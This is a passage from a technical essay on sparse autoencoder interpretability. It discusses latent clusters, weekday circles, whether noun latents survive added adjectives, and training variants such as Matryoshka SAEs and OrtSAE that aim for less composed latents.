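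The labels are also less exact than they appear in the table, because the researchers sorted the phrases by keyword. Their group for "each of" and "both of" also includes "neither of" and "either of". The latent for "one of" a stated number, as in "one of five members", fires on "of", before the number appears. Gemma processes text from left to right, so the latent can at most reflect a prediction that a number will follow.

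Another Gemma cluster is a better example of composition. One latent separates past from present, and two others separate "start" from "begin". Verb and tense are different properties, and the three latents cover all four combinations. A similar cluster separates "low" from "high", and also separates the plain form of each word from forms such as "higher" and "highest".

How latents encode amounts also depends on the SAE. The SAE described above has an L0 of about 80. In another SAE for the same layer, with an L0 of 22, Clarke and colleagues found a similar cluster of five latents with more distinct categories and apparently less mixing. This fits the argument that sparsity favours one latent per combination. Because the model is the same in both cases, a mixture of latents does not directly show how the model represents quantity.

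### Position in a web address

In layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a cluster of five latents fires on the random-looking characters at the end of short web addresses, such as links on Twitter. Four of the latents are each most active at a different distance from the start of that string. The fifth mainly responds to lower-case letters. On the map, single-character tokens line up by position, from 0 to about 10.

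Four latents can distinguish more than four positions if their ranges overlap, because the ratio of two latents' activations shows where a token lies between their peaks. Clarke and colleagues proposed training a classifier to recover the position from the latents and comparing it with one that uses the model's activations. Without that test, we don't know how precisely the latents encode position. They also note that a larger SAE might have one latent for each position, so the overlap may come from the small dictionary.

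A position is one quantity with many values, so these latents look like pieces of one feature. The lower-case latent adds a second property, and only that pairing resembles "blue" and "square". Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which represents the number of characters in a line of text along a curve. Within a family of sparse latents, each latent covers part of that curve.

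### Clusters that may reflect ambiguity

Another cluster in layer 8 of GPT-2 small has five latents for the word "how". Some respond when "how" expresses degree ("how difficult this issue is"), some when it expresses manner ("how doctors can ethically use") and some when it asks a question ("How did you guys meet?"). Tokens between these groups on the map activate several latents at once. One is in the phrase "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement. Clarke and colleagues suggest that the mixture may show the model's uncertainty about the meaning, which would help detect instructions that are ambiguous to the model.

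People judge ambiguity from the whole sentence, but GPT-2's activations at "how" depend only on the text before it, so a question mark at the end cannot affect them. A fairer test would show readers only the preceding text. Researchers could also compare the latents with the model's predictions, because different words tend to follow each use of "how": an adjective for degree, a noun or pronoun for manner, and a verb such as "did" for a question. If the mixture reflects uncertainty, the relative strength of the latents should follow the probabilities of those continuations.

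The second example is a cluster in Gemma-2-2B for possessive apostrophes. Clarke and colleagues describe its three corners as things, specific people or groups, and generic people, with mixtures in between. Their printed examples suggest that the two corners for people differ instead in how the possessive is written. All eight examples of "generic people" have a bare apostrophe after a final "s", as in "the sellers' promise", and two of them are the surnames Jones and Majors. All eight examples of "specific people" have an apostrophe followed by "s", including "buyer's", "owner's" and "woman's".

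The latents may therefore separate people from things, and then one spelling of the possessive from the other. The spelling is always clear at that token, so uncertainty would be a poor explanation for mixtures of the two latents for people. Sixteen examples are too few to confirm this interpretation, but they show how easily researchers can choose a plausible but wrong label when they read a map by eye.

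### Number words

A cluster in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B fits neither category. It fires on the words "two" to "ten", but not on digits or the word "one". Two of its latents each fire more strongly for larger numbers, so no mixture of latents is needed to represent size.

To find out why "one" was missing, Clarke and colleagues trained a linear probe for number words. The latent closest to the probe's direction responds most to "one" but rarely fires with the others. The clustering had therefore worked correctly, since the latents do behave differently. Clarke and colleagues suspect that absorption is the cause.

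In layer 21, a cluster of latents responds to the ordinals "first", "second", "third" and so on. The early ordinals have fairly specific latents, while the later ones mostly activate a shared latent, and the map no longer separates words after about "fifth". Three of the latents look like "first" latents when viewed alone, but within the cluster only one responds most to "first". The other two respond about equally to all the ordinals.

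### Circles in the model's own activations

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, had already mapped groups of latents in a different way. They grouped latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions instead of by co-occurrence. They reconstructed each activation vector from the group's latents alone and ran PCA on the reconstructions, so their maps do lie in the model's activation space. They found circles for days, months and years of the twentieth century in GPT-2 small, and for days and months in Mistral 7B.

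They call a feature with several dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude would be reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds would be reducible because a dog has only one breed. Real data never meet the definition perfectly, so they scored 1,000 groups of GPT-2 latents by how close they came. The three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th.

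The two kinds of map can lead to opposite conclusions about the same latents. If seven latents, one for each day of the week, fire one at a time, then like the dog breeds they look reducible on a map of latent activations. On a map of reconstructed vectors, the same tokens can lie on a flat circle, which is irreducible.

Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day, and set the rest of the activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation. A plane found with SAE latents worked nearly as well as one fitted directly to the model's activations. GPT-2 also has a weekday circle but solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, so a model can have a circle without using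 it for this task.

Recent evidence casts doubt on whether the circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early" and "very late" shifted a day towards the previous or next one, as if the circle represented time. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, repeated the test in Llama-3.1-8B and found shifts of at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large move outside the plane of the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

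Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Part of the effect comes from the model's scores for the day names. A concept with seven fixed values may also be unusually discrete.

If they are right, each weekday latent matches one of the model's states rather than an arbitrary slice of a continuous feature. The circle still matters because it gives the states a shared geometry that a list of seven latents does not show.

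They also found that in ambiguous sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", greater uncertainty moved the activation 21–27% closer to the centre. The activation stayed near the line from the centre to one of the days, rather than moving to a point between them. An SAE might represent this as one day latent firing more weakly, with no co-occurrence. Clarke and colleagues had similarly guessed that the strength of a day latent reflects certainty, because it fires more on "Friday" than on "Fri". But the result for the flight sentences comes from activations at the final full stop, not at the name of the day, so the two findings may have different causes.

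### How SAEs cover features with several dimensions

An SAE can represent a curved feature with a few latents that fire together or with many that take turns. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* proves how costly the second option is. Suppose a feature has $d$ dimensions and strength $t$, and takes every value within some range. If at most $k$ latents may be active for it, with $k < d$, then keeping the error below $\varepsilon$ requires a number of latents that grows at least as fast as

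$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

If an SAE represents a continuous circle in a plane with $N$ evenly spaced latents, and only one is active at a time, the largest error is $\sin(\pi/N)$ times the radius. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many latents. With seven latents the error can reach 43% of the radius, and reducing it to 10% takes 32. If two latents could be active at once, three would be enough to represent every point exactly. But seven latents firing one at a time also have no error if the model uses only seven points on the circle and each point has its own latent. The number of latents alone therefore doesn't show whether an SAE has split a continuous feature into pieces.

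In the Ising model of Bhalla and colleagues, latents that jointly span a feature have positive couplings, while latents that tend to fire one at a time have negative ones. A search for latents that often fire together will miss the second kind unless something links them, as the hub links the weekdays. In one SAE, a search that used both positive and negative couplings recovered groups for temperature and colour, and an unexpected group for measurement error in scientific text.

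Another option is to use groups of decoder directions as the SAE's units, as in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. Each group counts as one active unit however many of its directions it uses. In GPT-2 small, a single group of six directions identified the member of a category, such as which weekday or country, with 86% accuracy, compared with 69% for up to six latents from the best ordinary SAE. The groups reconstructed activations slightly less well, and short descriptions predicted their firing less accurately.

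A causal test also shows that Mistral 7B uses what the month group represents, though not that it uses the order of the months. On prompts where the model gave 86% probability to the name of a month, removing the part of the activation in the month group's subspace reduced that probability to 41%, while removing the weekday group's part left it at 85%. A group need not match a single feature, since one group in GPT-2 responds to days, months, years and seasons.

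### Telling the three readings apart

The three readings make different predictions about where mixtures occur and what happens when researchers change one latent.

| Reading | Where latents should mix | Effect of changing one latent |
|---|---|---|
| Features combining | In all pairings of two properties | Changes one property and leaves the other alone |
| One feature in pieces | Between neighbouring values, in any context | Moves the value along its range |
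| Undecided meaning | Only where the preceding text leaves the meaning open | Makes one meaning more likely and the other less |

Adding text before the word is a simple way to test for uncertainty. With enough context, only the latents for one meaning of "how" should activate. But "most of" should activate both of its latents whatever the context, because "most" does not express uncertainty between "some" and "all".

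Separating the first two readings is harder and requires an intervention. In the "start" and "begin" cluster, researchers could change the tense latent and check whether the model treats "start" as "started" and "begin" as "began", without confusing the verbs. For amounts, they could strengthen the "all of" latent relative to the "some of" latent and check whether the model's inferences change gradually. However, the prompt would still contain the word "most", which could override the edit, as the prompt may have done when the model still placed Tokyo in Japan.

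*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) tried to distinguish groups of latents that represent a real mixture from groups whose latents merely cover different parts of one variable. It grouped latents for Gemma-2-9B by decoder direction and fitted a simplex (a triangle or its equivalent with more corners) to each group. A token's position in the simplex gives the share of each corner in the mixture. If the model represents a real mixture, that position should predict the model's next-token probabilities better than any single latent does.

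Five of 13 promising groups passed the test for tokens near the corners, in the interior or both. None of the three comparison groups of randomly chosen latents passed. This is good evidence that some groups carry information that no single latent has. But it does not rule out one feature cut into pieces, as Levinson believes. Each position latent in the web-address cluster covers only part of the string, so together they would probably also predict better than any one of them. A better comparison would base the rival prediction on all of the group's latents instead of only the best one.

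Levinson also steered the model towards the corners of each simplex, and another language model judged whether the new text matched the intended corner. The random groups scored between 0.15 and 0.36, about the same as most of the real groups. A group of six latents that seems to separate first, second and third person scored highest, at 0.42, and was the only group that both had a positive steering score and passed the prediction test. Even for this group, the judge could not reliably recognise the second-person corner in unedited text.

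## Do the latents of a phrase add up from those of its words?

Researchers can start from a phrase and predict its latents, instead of starting from latents that fire together and looking for a meaning. If an SAE has separate latents for shovels and for yellow things, "yellow shovel" should keep the latents of "shovel" and add those of "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested whether nouns keep their latents in such phrases and found that a single adjective often switches off a large share of them.

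### Signatures and unions

The signature of an input $x$ is the set of latents active on it:

$$S(x) = \{\,i : f_i(x) > 0\,\}$$

If a word has several tokens, its signature contains every latent that is active on at least one of them. An SAE is union-consistent for inputs $A$ and $B$ if their combination activates exactly the latents in $U = S(A) \cup S(B)$. Two scores measure how close it comes:

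$$\text{recall} = \frac{|S(AB) \cap U|}{|U|}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|S(AB) \cap U|}{|S(AB)|}$$

Recall falls when expected latents are missing, and precision falls when unexpected ones appear. The lost-latent rate covers only the noun. For a prompt $t_0$ with the noun alone and a prompt $t_k$ with $k$ adjectives before it, the rate is

$$R^{(k)} = \frac{|S(t_0) \setminus S(t_k)|}{|S(t_0)|}$$

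The numerator counts the latents that are active on the noun in $t_0$ but not in $t_k$.

Suppose "shovel" activates four latents, for tools, digging, metal objects and nouns that directly follow "a". "Yellow" activates two, for yellow and for colours in general. "Yellow shovel" activates the latents for tools, digging and yellow, plus one for nouns that follow an adjective. The union of the two words' latents has six members, and the phrase activates three of them, so recall is 0.50. Three of the phrase's four latents are in the union, so precision is 0.75. The phrase doesn't activate two of the four "shovel" latents, those for metal objects and for nouns that directly follow "a", so the lost-latent rate is 50%.

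Both losses could be reasonable. Many yellow shovels are plastic toys, so metal is less likely, and the noun no longer directly follows "a". The rate also counts weak and strong latents equally. If the four latents on "shovel" had activations of 10, 6, 1 and 1, losing the two weak ones would give a rate of 50%, even though they supplied only 11% of the total activation.

### Synthetic features mostly add up

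Bolik and colleagues first checked whether SAEs can be union-consistent. They built vectors of 50 numbers from 10, 50 or 100 nearly perpendicular features, each present independently in 20% of inputs. They trained SAEs with 8 to 100 latents and an L1 penalty, then compared the signature of each pair of features with the union of the two features' individual signatures. Recall and precision were mostly between 0.8 and 1. When narrow SAEs failed, the pair's signature was mainly missing latents that were in the union.

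In a larger version with up to 5,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, very narrow SAEs scored poorly. Scores rose sharply as the number of latents approached the number of features, and with 5,000 features some narrower SAEs also did well.

An SAE can have a high average score even if some of its latents are composed. In the four-feature experiment by Chanin and Till, one of the six pairs had a combined latent that replaced the two separate ones. That SAE would score zero on this pair but could still average about 0.83 across all six. In the larger test, which had 5,000 features, the test vectors had one or two active features, while a typical training vector had about 1,000. The features were also independent, which removes the correlations that cause hedging and absorption. The toy study therefore shows that union consistency is possible under favourable conditions, but it can't be used to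 predict results for language models.

### Adding adjectives to 200 nouns

In the language-model study, Bolik and colleagues put 200 nouns into the sentence "This is a …" with up to five compatible adjectives, such as ones for colour, size or condition. They compared signatures only at the noun's tokens, where the vector can include information from the adjectives because they come before the noun.

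They used the five sizes of Google's Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and three other models. In Gemma 3 270M, the noun typically lost between 20% and 60% of its latents. Across the models, the share lost with one adjective tended to rise with depth and levelled off at around 50% in the later layers. Increasing the number of adjectives to five raised the share by roughly 20 percentage points, with most of the increase coming early.

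Comparing each prompt with the one before it showed that the first adjective usually caused the largest loss. Bolik and colleagues suggest that it changes a bare noun into a described one, and that later adjectives fit into a representation that has already changed. A simpler reason may also contribute, which is that the first adjective changes the word before the noun from an article to an adjective, while later ones leave an adjective there.

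We would expect the lower loss in early layers if the vector at the noun still contains little information from the words before it. An SAE can then look union-consistent simply because "shovel" has nearly the same vector in both prompts.

The study measured which latents were lost, but did not check whether "yellow" latents appear at the noun or whether the phrase activates latents that neither word activates alone. A composed "yellow shovel" latent would be in this last group.

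### Earlier layers and pre-activations

Bolik and colleagues next tested whether the lost latents had been active earlier in the model by applying the SAE from the layer where the loss occurred to the same phrase's activations at every earlier layer. They also examined the pre-activations, which are the encoder's outputs before the activation function sets most of them to zero. A pre-activation near zero means the latent's encoder direction hardly matches the activation vector, while a strongly negative one means the vector points away from that direction.

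| Model | SAE type | Lost latents active in an earlier layer | Their pre-activations at the noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, five sizes | JumpReLU with Matryoshka training | Typically 50–80% at the peak in middle layers | Mostly near zero |
| GPT-2 small | TopK | Typically 50–80% at the peak in middle layers | Neither group large |
| Llama 3.1 8B | JumpReLU | About 40% throughout | More often near zero than negative |
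| Mistral 7B | ReLU | About 80%, in the few layers available | Almost all negative |

In the Gemma models, most of the latents that were active earlier were active on the noun itself. Bolik and colleagues think this suggests that the model had already used the information, so an SAE at a single layer misses it. But an SAE trained on one layer may be unreliable on another, and checking many layers gives each latent many chances to fire. It would help to know how often latents that the phrase never loses, or latents chosen at random, pass the same check.

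The differences in the last column may partly reflect the choice of cut-off. For Gemma, "near zero" means within the latent's own learned threshold. For the other models, it means between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the scale of their activations. A ReLU latent is off only when its pre-activation is zero or below, so in Mistral the "near zero" group covers only values from −0.1 to 0.

For GPT-2, the result suggests competition between latents. If an inactive latent's pre-activation is neither negative nor near zero, it must be above 0.1. A TopK SAE can still switch that latent off because other latents have higher pre-activations.

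An encoder that switches from a "shovel" latent to a "yellow shovel" latent only needs to push the old latent's pre-activation down to its threshold, so near-zero values are not evidence against such a switch. In the construction that Till's readers worked out, the separate latents have pre-activations of exactly zero when the combined latent replaces them.

### Latents also drop out when the meaning stays the same

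A lost-latent rate of 50% is hard to interpret without knowing how many latents drop out for reasons unrelated to composition. Bolik and colleagues report no test with an insertion that doesn't change the noun's meaning. The closest comparison is in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*. Mei and Ma (2026) changed 1,000 prompts in six ways and measured the same kind of rate at a word they left unchanged, averaging it over 27 SAEs for eight language models.

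| Change to the prompt | Share of latents lost |
|---|---|
| Competing task added before it | 49% |
| Label or other format added around it | 48% |
| Unrelated sentence added before it | 47% |
| Instruction such as "restate and answer" added | 45% |
| Extra punctuation | 19% |
| Another word replaced by one of the same type | 13% |

In one example, the prompt is about Maya buying tickets for a jazz concert, and the added sentence is about an office window that was closed before lunch. Such additions remove about as many latents as an adjective does in the later layers of the models that Bolik and colleagues studied. The prompts and most of the SAEs differ, and an added sentence is a bigger change than an added word. Still, the comparison makes it doubtful that all of the loss in "yellow shovel" comes from how colour and object combine.

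*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found similar instability under paraphrase. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 small and divided the selected latents into eight equal groups by how far their scores lay above the cut-off. When GPT-4o reworded the text, 94% of the latents closest to the cut-off dropped out, compared with 0.6% of those furthest above it and an average of about 51% across all eight groups. They used one averaged vector per text instead of the vector at a single word, so the average isn't directly comparable with the lost-latent rate. But it shows that half of a signature can change while the strongest latents stay. Weighting the lost-latent rate by activation would show whether adjectives also remove mostly weak latents.

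### Which explanations remain?

Bolik and colleagues note that a TopK SAE cannot, in general, activate the union of the words' latents. Its number of active latents is fixed, so on a single token every new latent replaces an old one. If "shovel" already activates $k$ latents and "yellow" requires five new ones, the lost-latent rate is at least $5/k$. This limit applies to the GPT-2 SAEs but can't explain the losses in general, because the Gemma SAEs have no fixed number of active latents per token and lose similar shares.

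Accidental overlap between latent directions could also explain the losses. These directions are not exactly perpendicular, so adding "yellow" could lower the pre-activations of unrelated latents. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added random mixtures of up to 2,000 decoder directions to the noun's vector, scaled to the same length as that vector. In Gemma, mixtures with positive weights caused losses of a similar size in some early and middle layers, whereas the losses from real adjectives tend to grow with depth. The researchers conclude that overlap may contribute but is unlikely to be the main cause. The test is rough, since a random mixture as long as the noun's vector is a much larger disturbance than one adjective is likely to cause.

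They also doubt that absorption is the main cause, because the Gemma SAEs all use Matryoshka training, which reduces absorption, and still show the same broad trends as the others. However, none of the other models had Matryoshka SAEs, so the comparison mixes the effect of the training method with differences between models. Separating the two would require one SAE with Matryoshka training and one without, for the same model and layer and with the same width and L0. The comparison also provides little evidence about composed latents that don't involve absorption.

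The model itself may represent a noun differently when an adjective describes it, and none of the checks rules this out. Research on other representations gives only indirect evidence. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (2025) reports that in embedding models from Google and Mistral, the sum of the vectors for "red" and "ball" represents "red ball" almost as well as the vector for "red-colored ball" does. If the same were true of the vector at a noun inside a language model, the SAE would be responsible for much of the loss. In *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026), linear classifiers could predict entailments between adjective–noun phrases from the hidden states of language models, usually best in the intermediate layers. The models therefore represent something about the combination, but this result doesn't show whether they do so by addition.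 A direct test would be to subtract the vector at "shovel" from the vector at the same word in "yellow shovel" and check whether the difference is the same when "yellow" describes other nouns.

The last possibility is that the SAE switches to a composed latent. *PolySAE* (Koromilas, Demou and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for such latents that does not depend on the sparsity penalty. An ordinary decoder can only add directions, so it must represent "Starbucks" with either a dedicated latent or separate "star" and "coffee" latents. The separate latents would not distinguish "Starbucks" from a text that merely mentions both. This argument applies best to names and idioms whose meaning goes beyond their parts, and less well to a phrase like "yellow shovel", which means little more than its two words combined.

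Composed latents for specific pairs are also unlikely to explain losses on this scale. Few texts mention yellow shovels, so sparse training is unlikely to produce a latent for that pair. Latents for broader combinations, such as "coloured tool" or "object with a description", are more plausible because they would apply to many of the 200 nouns. The study cannot show whether such latents exist, since it did not examine the latents that the phrases gained.

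The result is stronger evidence against a simple compositional code, in which each latent depends only on whether its own property is present. The latents' effects may still add up even if their activity does not. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (Ma, Mei and Sala, 2026) removed different subsets of the 16 most active latents on a prompt and measured the change in the model's behaviour. In Mistral 7B, adding up the latents' separate effects left about 2% of the variation in a grammar task unexplained, compared with 12% for randomly rotated directions in the same space. This supports using latents as units for predicting behaviour, but a composed latent could also have additive effects.

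Researchers could test for composed latents by comparing common phrases such as "red wine" with rare ones such as "purple wine", in a narrow and a wide SAE for the same layer. If composed latents cause the loss of the noun's latents, common phrases should lose a larger share than rare ones, and the gap should grow with width. If any change in the preceding words causes the loss, both kinds of phrase should lose about the same share.

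## Can a change in training make latents less composed?

If sparse training causes composition, a change in training should reduce it. Researchers have tried training small dictionaries inside a large one, penalising latents with similar directions, and penalising directions that a meta-SAE can rebuild. Each change made latents more atomic by its designers' measures, but the designers didn't all define "atomic" the same way, and few tests used data with known features.

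### Small dictionaries inside a large one

A Matryoshka SAE, which takes its name from Russian nesting dolls, trains several dictionaries at once, and each forms the first part of the next. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, the main SAEs for Gemma-2-2B have 65,536 latents. The nested dictionaries contain the first 2,048, 6,144, 14,336 and 30,720 latents, and finally all of them. Each has to reconstruct the activation vector without the latents that come after it, and the loss adds up their errors:

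$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| \mathbf{x} - \mathbf{b}^{\text{dec}} - \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i \Big\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of nested sizes. BatchTopK keeps the latents sparse, so the loss needs no sparsity penalty.

Suppose an "animal" latent is among the first 2,048 and a "dog" latent comes later. In an ordinary SAE, the "dog" latent can absorb the animal feature without harming the reconstruction. But in a Matryoshka SAE, the smallest dictionary has no "dog" latent. If the two features are perpendicular and have strength 1, that dictionary's squared error on a dog is 1 when "animal" fires and 2 when it doesn't. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss for every nested dictionary that contains "animal" but not "dog".

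The same reasoning applies to "blue square" if separate "blue" and "square" latents come early. Both must fire for the smaller dictionaries to reconstruct blue squares, so a later "blue square" latent would add nothing. But the last step adds 34,816 latents, more than half the dictionary, and these contribute only to the full reconstruction. The nested losses do not stop one of these late latents from combining two features that have no earlier latents of their own.

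At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05 on the first-letter task, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed an average of one latent per letter instead of three. Its decoder directions were also less similar to their nearest neighbours. In a separate pair of SAEs with 36,864 latents, a meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the Matryoshka SAE's decoder directions and 55% in the BatchTopK SAE's. The BatchTopK figure rose with dictionary size while the Matryoshka figure stayed roughly level, as we would expect if ordinary training uses extra latents for combinations.

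The Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the model's activations (70% instead of 72%) and took about 50% longer to train. Variants of the loss give some evidence that the nesting itself causes the improvement. With three nested dictionaries instead of five, the reconstruction preserved the model's predictions better, but absorption increased. Giving the larger dictionaries more weight had a similar effect. However, *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same latents across training runs or sparsity levels.

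### Penalising similar directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, start from a BatchTopK SAE and add a penalty on similar decoder directions. Comparing all 65,536 latents with each other would involve about two billion pairs at every step. They instead divide the latents at random into $K = 8$ chunks and compare only those within the same chunk:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{orth}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{i \in C_k}\Big(\max_{j \in C_k,\; j \neq i}\cos(\mathbf{d}_i, \mathbf{d}_j)\Big)^2$$

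For each latent, the penalty counts only the nearest neighbour within the chunk $C_k$. The chunks change at every step, so any two latents share a chunk about an eighth of the time. *Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a related penalty that sums the squared overlaps of all pairs.

A "blue square" latent has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with a "blue" latent, which adds 0.5 to the inner sum, while perpendicular latents add nothing. The penalty therefore discourages a dictionary from containing both a combination and its parts. It does not penalize opposite directions, unlike the absolute-similarity penalty that failed in the toy model of Anders and colleagues. But it would not have solved their problem, because it is zero whether the latents lie along the axes or along the diagonals.

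The table gives results for layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 70. The third column is the cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour, averaged over latents. The fourth column is the variance explained by a meta-SAE a quarter of the dictionary's size, which Korznikov and colleagues use as their composition rate.

| SAE | Variance explained | Similarity | Composition rate | Absorption rate |
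|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.843 | 0.354 | 0.490 | 0.220 |
| Matryoshka | 0.811 | 0.148 | 0.349 | 0.015 |
| OrtSAE | 0.836 | 0.112 | 0.340 | 0.095 |

The pattern was the same in Llama-3-8B. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the source of the paper's main results, OrtSAE reduced absorption by 65% but the composition rate by only 15%. These percentages understate the change in shared structure, because a meta-SAE of this size could explain about 25% of the variance by copying a quarter of the directions, even if the directions had nothing in common. In the table, the variance explained beyond that 25% falls from 24 percentage points to 9.

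Matryoshka and OrtSAE have almost the same composition rate, but OrtSAE has six times as much absorption. The absorbed part of a latent can be small, as in the "short" latent, so latents can absorb features without their directions becoming very similar.

The measures of composition are also close to what OrtSAE's penalty directly reduces. In a dictionary of 65,536 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, the average similarity to the nearest neighbour would be roughly 0.09, not far below OrtSAE's 0.112, so the dictionary would look very atomic by this measure. Later sanity checks by Korznikov and colleagues showed that the problem would not show up in interpretability scores.

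Low similarity between decoder directions is more informative when training doesn't target it. In the toy models of *Sparse but Wrong*, these directions were least similar when the L0 was correct. The Matryoshka loss has no term for similarity, so the drop in similarity under that loss is better evidence of a change in what the latents represent.

OrtSAE also scored 6% higher on a test of whether switching off latents removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) suggests that this result adds little support for the claim that OrtSAE's latents are less composed. With some settings, the test score fell as SAEs trained for longer and was negatively correlated with how well they recovered planted features. Chanin's audit did not cover the absorption or meta-SAE measures.

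### Penalising what a meta-SAE can rebuild

Levinson trains the meta-SAE together with the main SAE instead of afterwards. The main SAE reads layer 20 of GPT-2 large and has 20,480 latents, about 64 of them active on each token. The meta-SAE has 1,800 meta-latents and uses about eight per decoder direction. If $\hat{\mathbf{d}}_i$ is its reconstruction of direction $\mathbf{d}_i$, the penalty for latent $i$ is

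$$p_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i - \hat{\mathbf{d}}_i\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

The penalty is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and approaches 0 as the error grows. The main SAE minimises its usual loss plus $\lambda_2$ times the average penalty. The constant $\sigma^2$ controls how strongly the penalty concentrates on the latents that are easiest to reconstruct.

Training repeats two phases:

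1. The main SAE trains for ten steps while the meta-SAE stays fixed. The penalty pushes each decoder direction away from its current reconstruction.
2. The meta-SAE trains for five steps on the new decoder directions.

If the meta-SAE were never updated, training could lower the penalty by moving latents to new directions that they still share. In the second phase, the meta-SAE can learn those directions too.

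Levinson tried three values each of $\lambda_2$ and $\sigma^2$. The table shows the results for $\sigma^2 = 1$, relative to an ordinary SAE. Co-occurrence is the mean absolute phi coefficient, where phi is the correlation between two latents' firing.

| $\lambda_2$ | Change in co-occurrence | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

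The middle setting gave the best result of all nine. The strongest penalty raised co-occurrence at every value of $\sigma^2$, so the results do not fit Levinson's description of an effect that grows steadily with $\lambda_2$.

The size of the improvement depends on the baseline. The ordinary SAE used for comparison had a mean absolute phi of 2.27 thousandths, so a 7.5% reduction gives about 2.10. But Levinson also trained four other ordinary SAEs independently, and these averaged 2.15, varying by about 0.01. Relative to that average, the reduction is only about 2%, and the other eight settings all have more co-occurrence than an ordinary SAE.

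The paper doesn't explain why the baseline is so far from the other four. Levinson also trained SAEs jointly with $\lambda_2 = 0$ and found no consistent difference from the baseline, which suggests that the baseline wasn't just an unlucky run. Perhaps the four extra SAEs differed in their training or measurement. Training several SAEs with and without the penalty and measuring them on the same tokens would settle the question. The reported significance test doesn't settle it, because it treats 209 million pairs of latents from two SAEs as the sample and ignores differences between training runs.

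The interpretability result does not depend on phi. Given a description of a latent, a language model had to tell real examples of the latent's activity from altered ones. Joint training raised the average score from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When Levinson matched each latent to its closest counterpart in the other SAE, the jointly trained latent scored higher in only 51.6% of pairs, so the improvement was far from general. In Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the score by 8.6%, but the effects on co-occurrence were small and mixed, and the SAEs had not finished training.

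### Two meanings of "more atomic"

In Levinson's examples, the ordinary SAE has one latent for the word "too", while the jointly trained SAE has one for "it was too hot" and another for "me too". In Gemma, a latent for "cookies" splits into one for food and two for web browsers. The split latents have fewer unrelated meanings, so they are more monosemantic in the terms used here.

That is different from breaking "Einstein" into parts. An occurrence of "too" normally has only one of the two senses, so the two new latents fire on different tokens. Einstein is a famous German scientist, so latents for those attributes would fire together. Levinson accepts that a latent for "Einstein" may still be a good use of a dictionary entry.

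Separating word senses could also create composed latents. If the model represents the word "too" and the idea of excess separately, a latent for "too" in the sense of excess combines them. The new latents were also not always easier to describe, and only four of the ten in Levinson's four examples scored higher than the latent they replaced.

OrtSAE has an example closer to removing composition. A BatchTopK latent that fires only on "Queen" is approximately the sum of two OrtSAE latents, one for the word "Queen" and one for royal titles and related concepts. OrtSAE therefore separates the specific word from a general concept that the BatchTopK latent had absorbed. But Korznikov and colleagues looked only for cases where the sum had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with the original latent, so the example does not show how common such splits are.

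Lower co-occurrence suits the first meaning of "atomic" better than the second. Suppose three colours and three shapes occur in all nine pairings equally often. A composed dictionary has one latent for each pairing. These latents never fire together, and any two of them have a phi of −0.125. An atomic dictionary has one latent for each colour and one for each shape. Two colour latents or two shape latents have a phi of −0.5, while a colour latent and a shape latent have a phi of 0. The mean absolute phi is 0.20 for the atomic dictionary and 0.125 for the composed one, so the composed dictionary would look more atomic by Levinson's measure.

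Peng and colleagues use "atomic" in another sense. Their atoms are the entries of a sparse dictionary that describes every activation vector exactly, whether or not people can think of simpler parts. "Einstein" could be such an atom. Under their assumptions, a large enough SAE with a suitable L0 should recover both general and specific features without a new penalty.

### Tests with planted features

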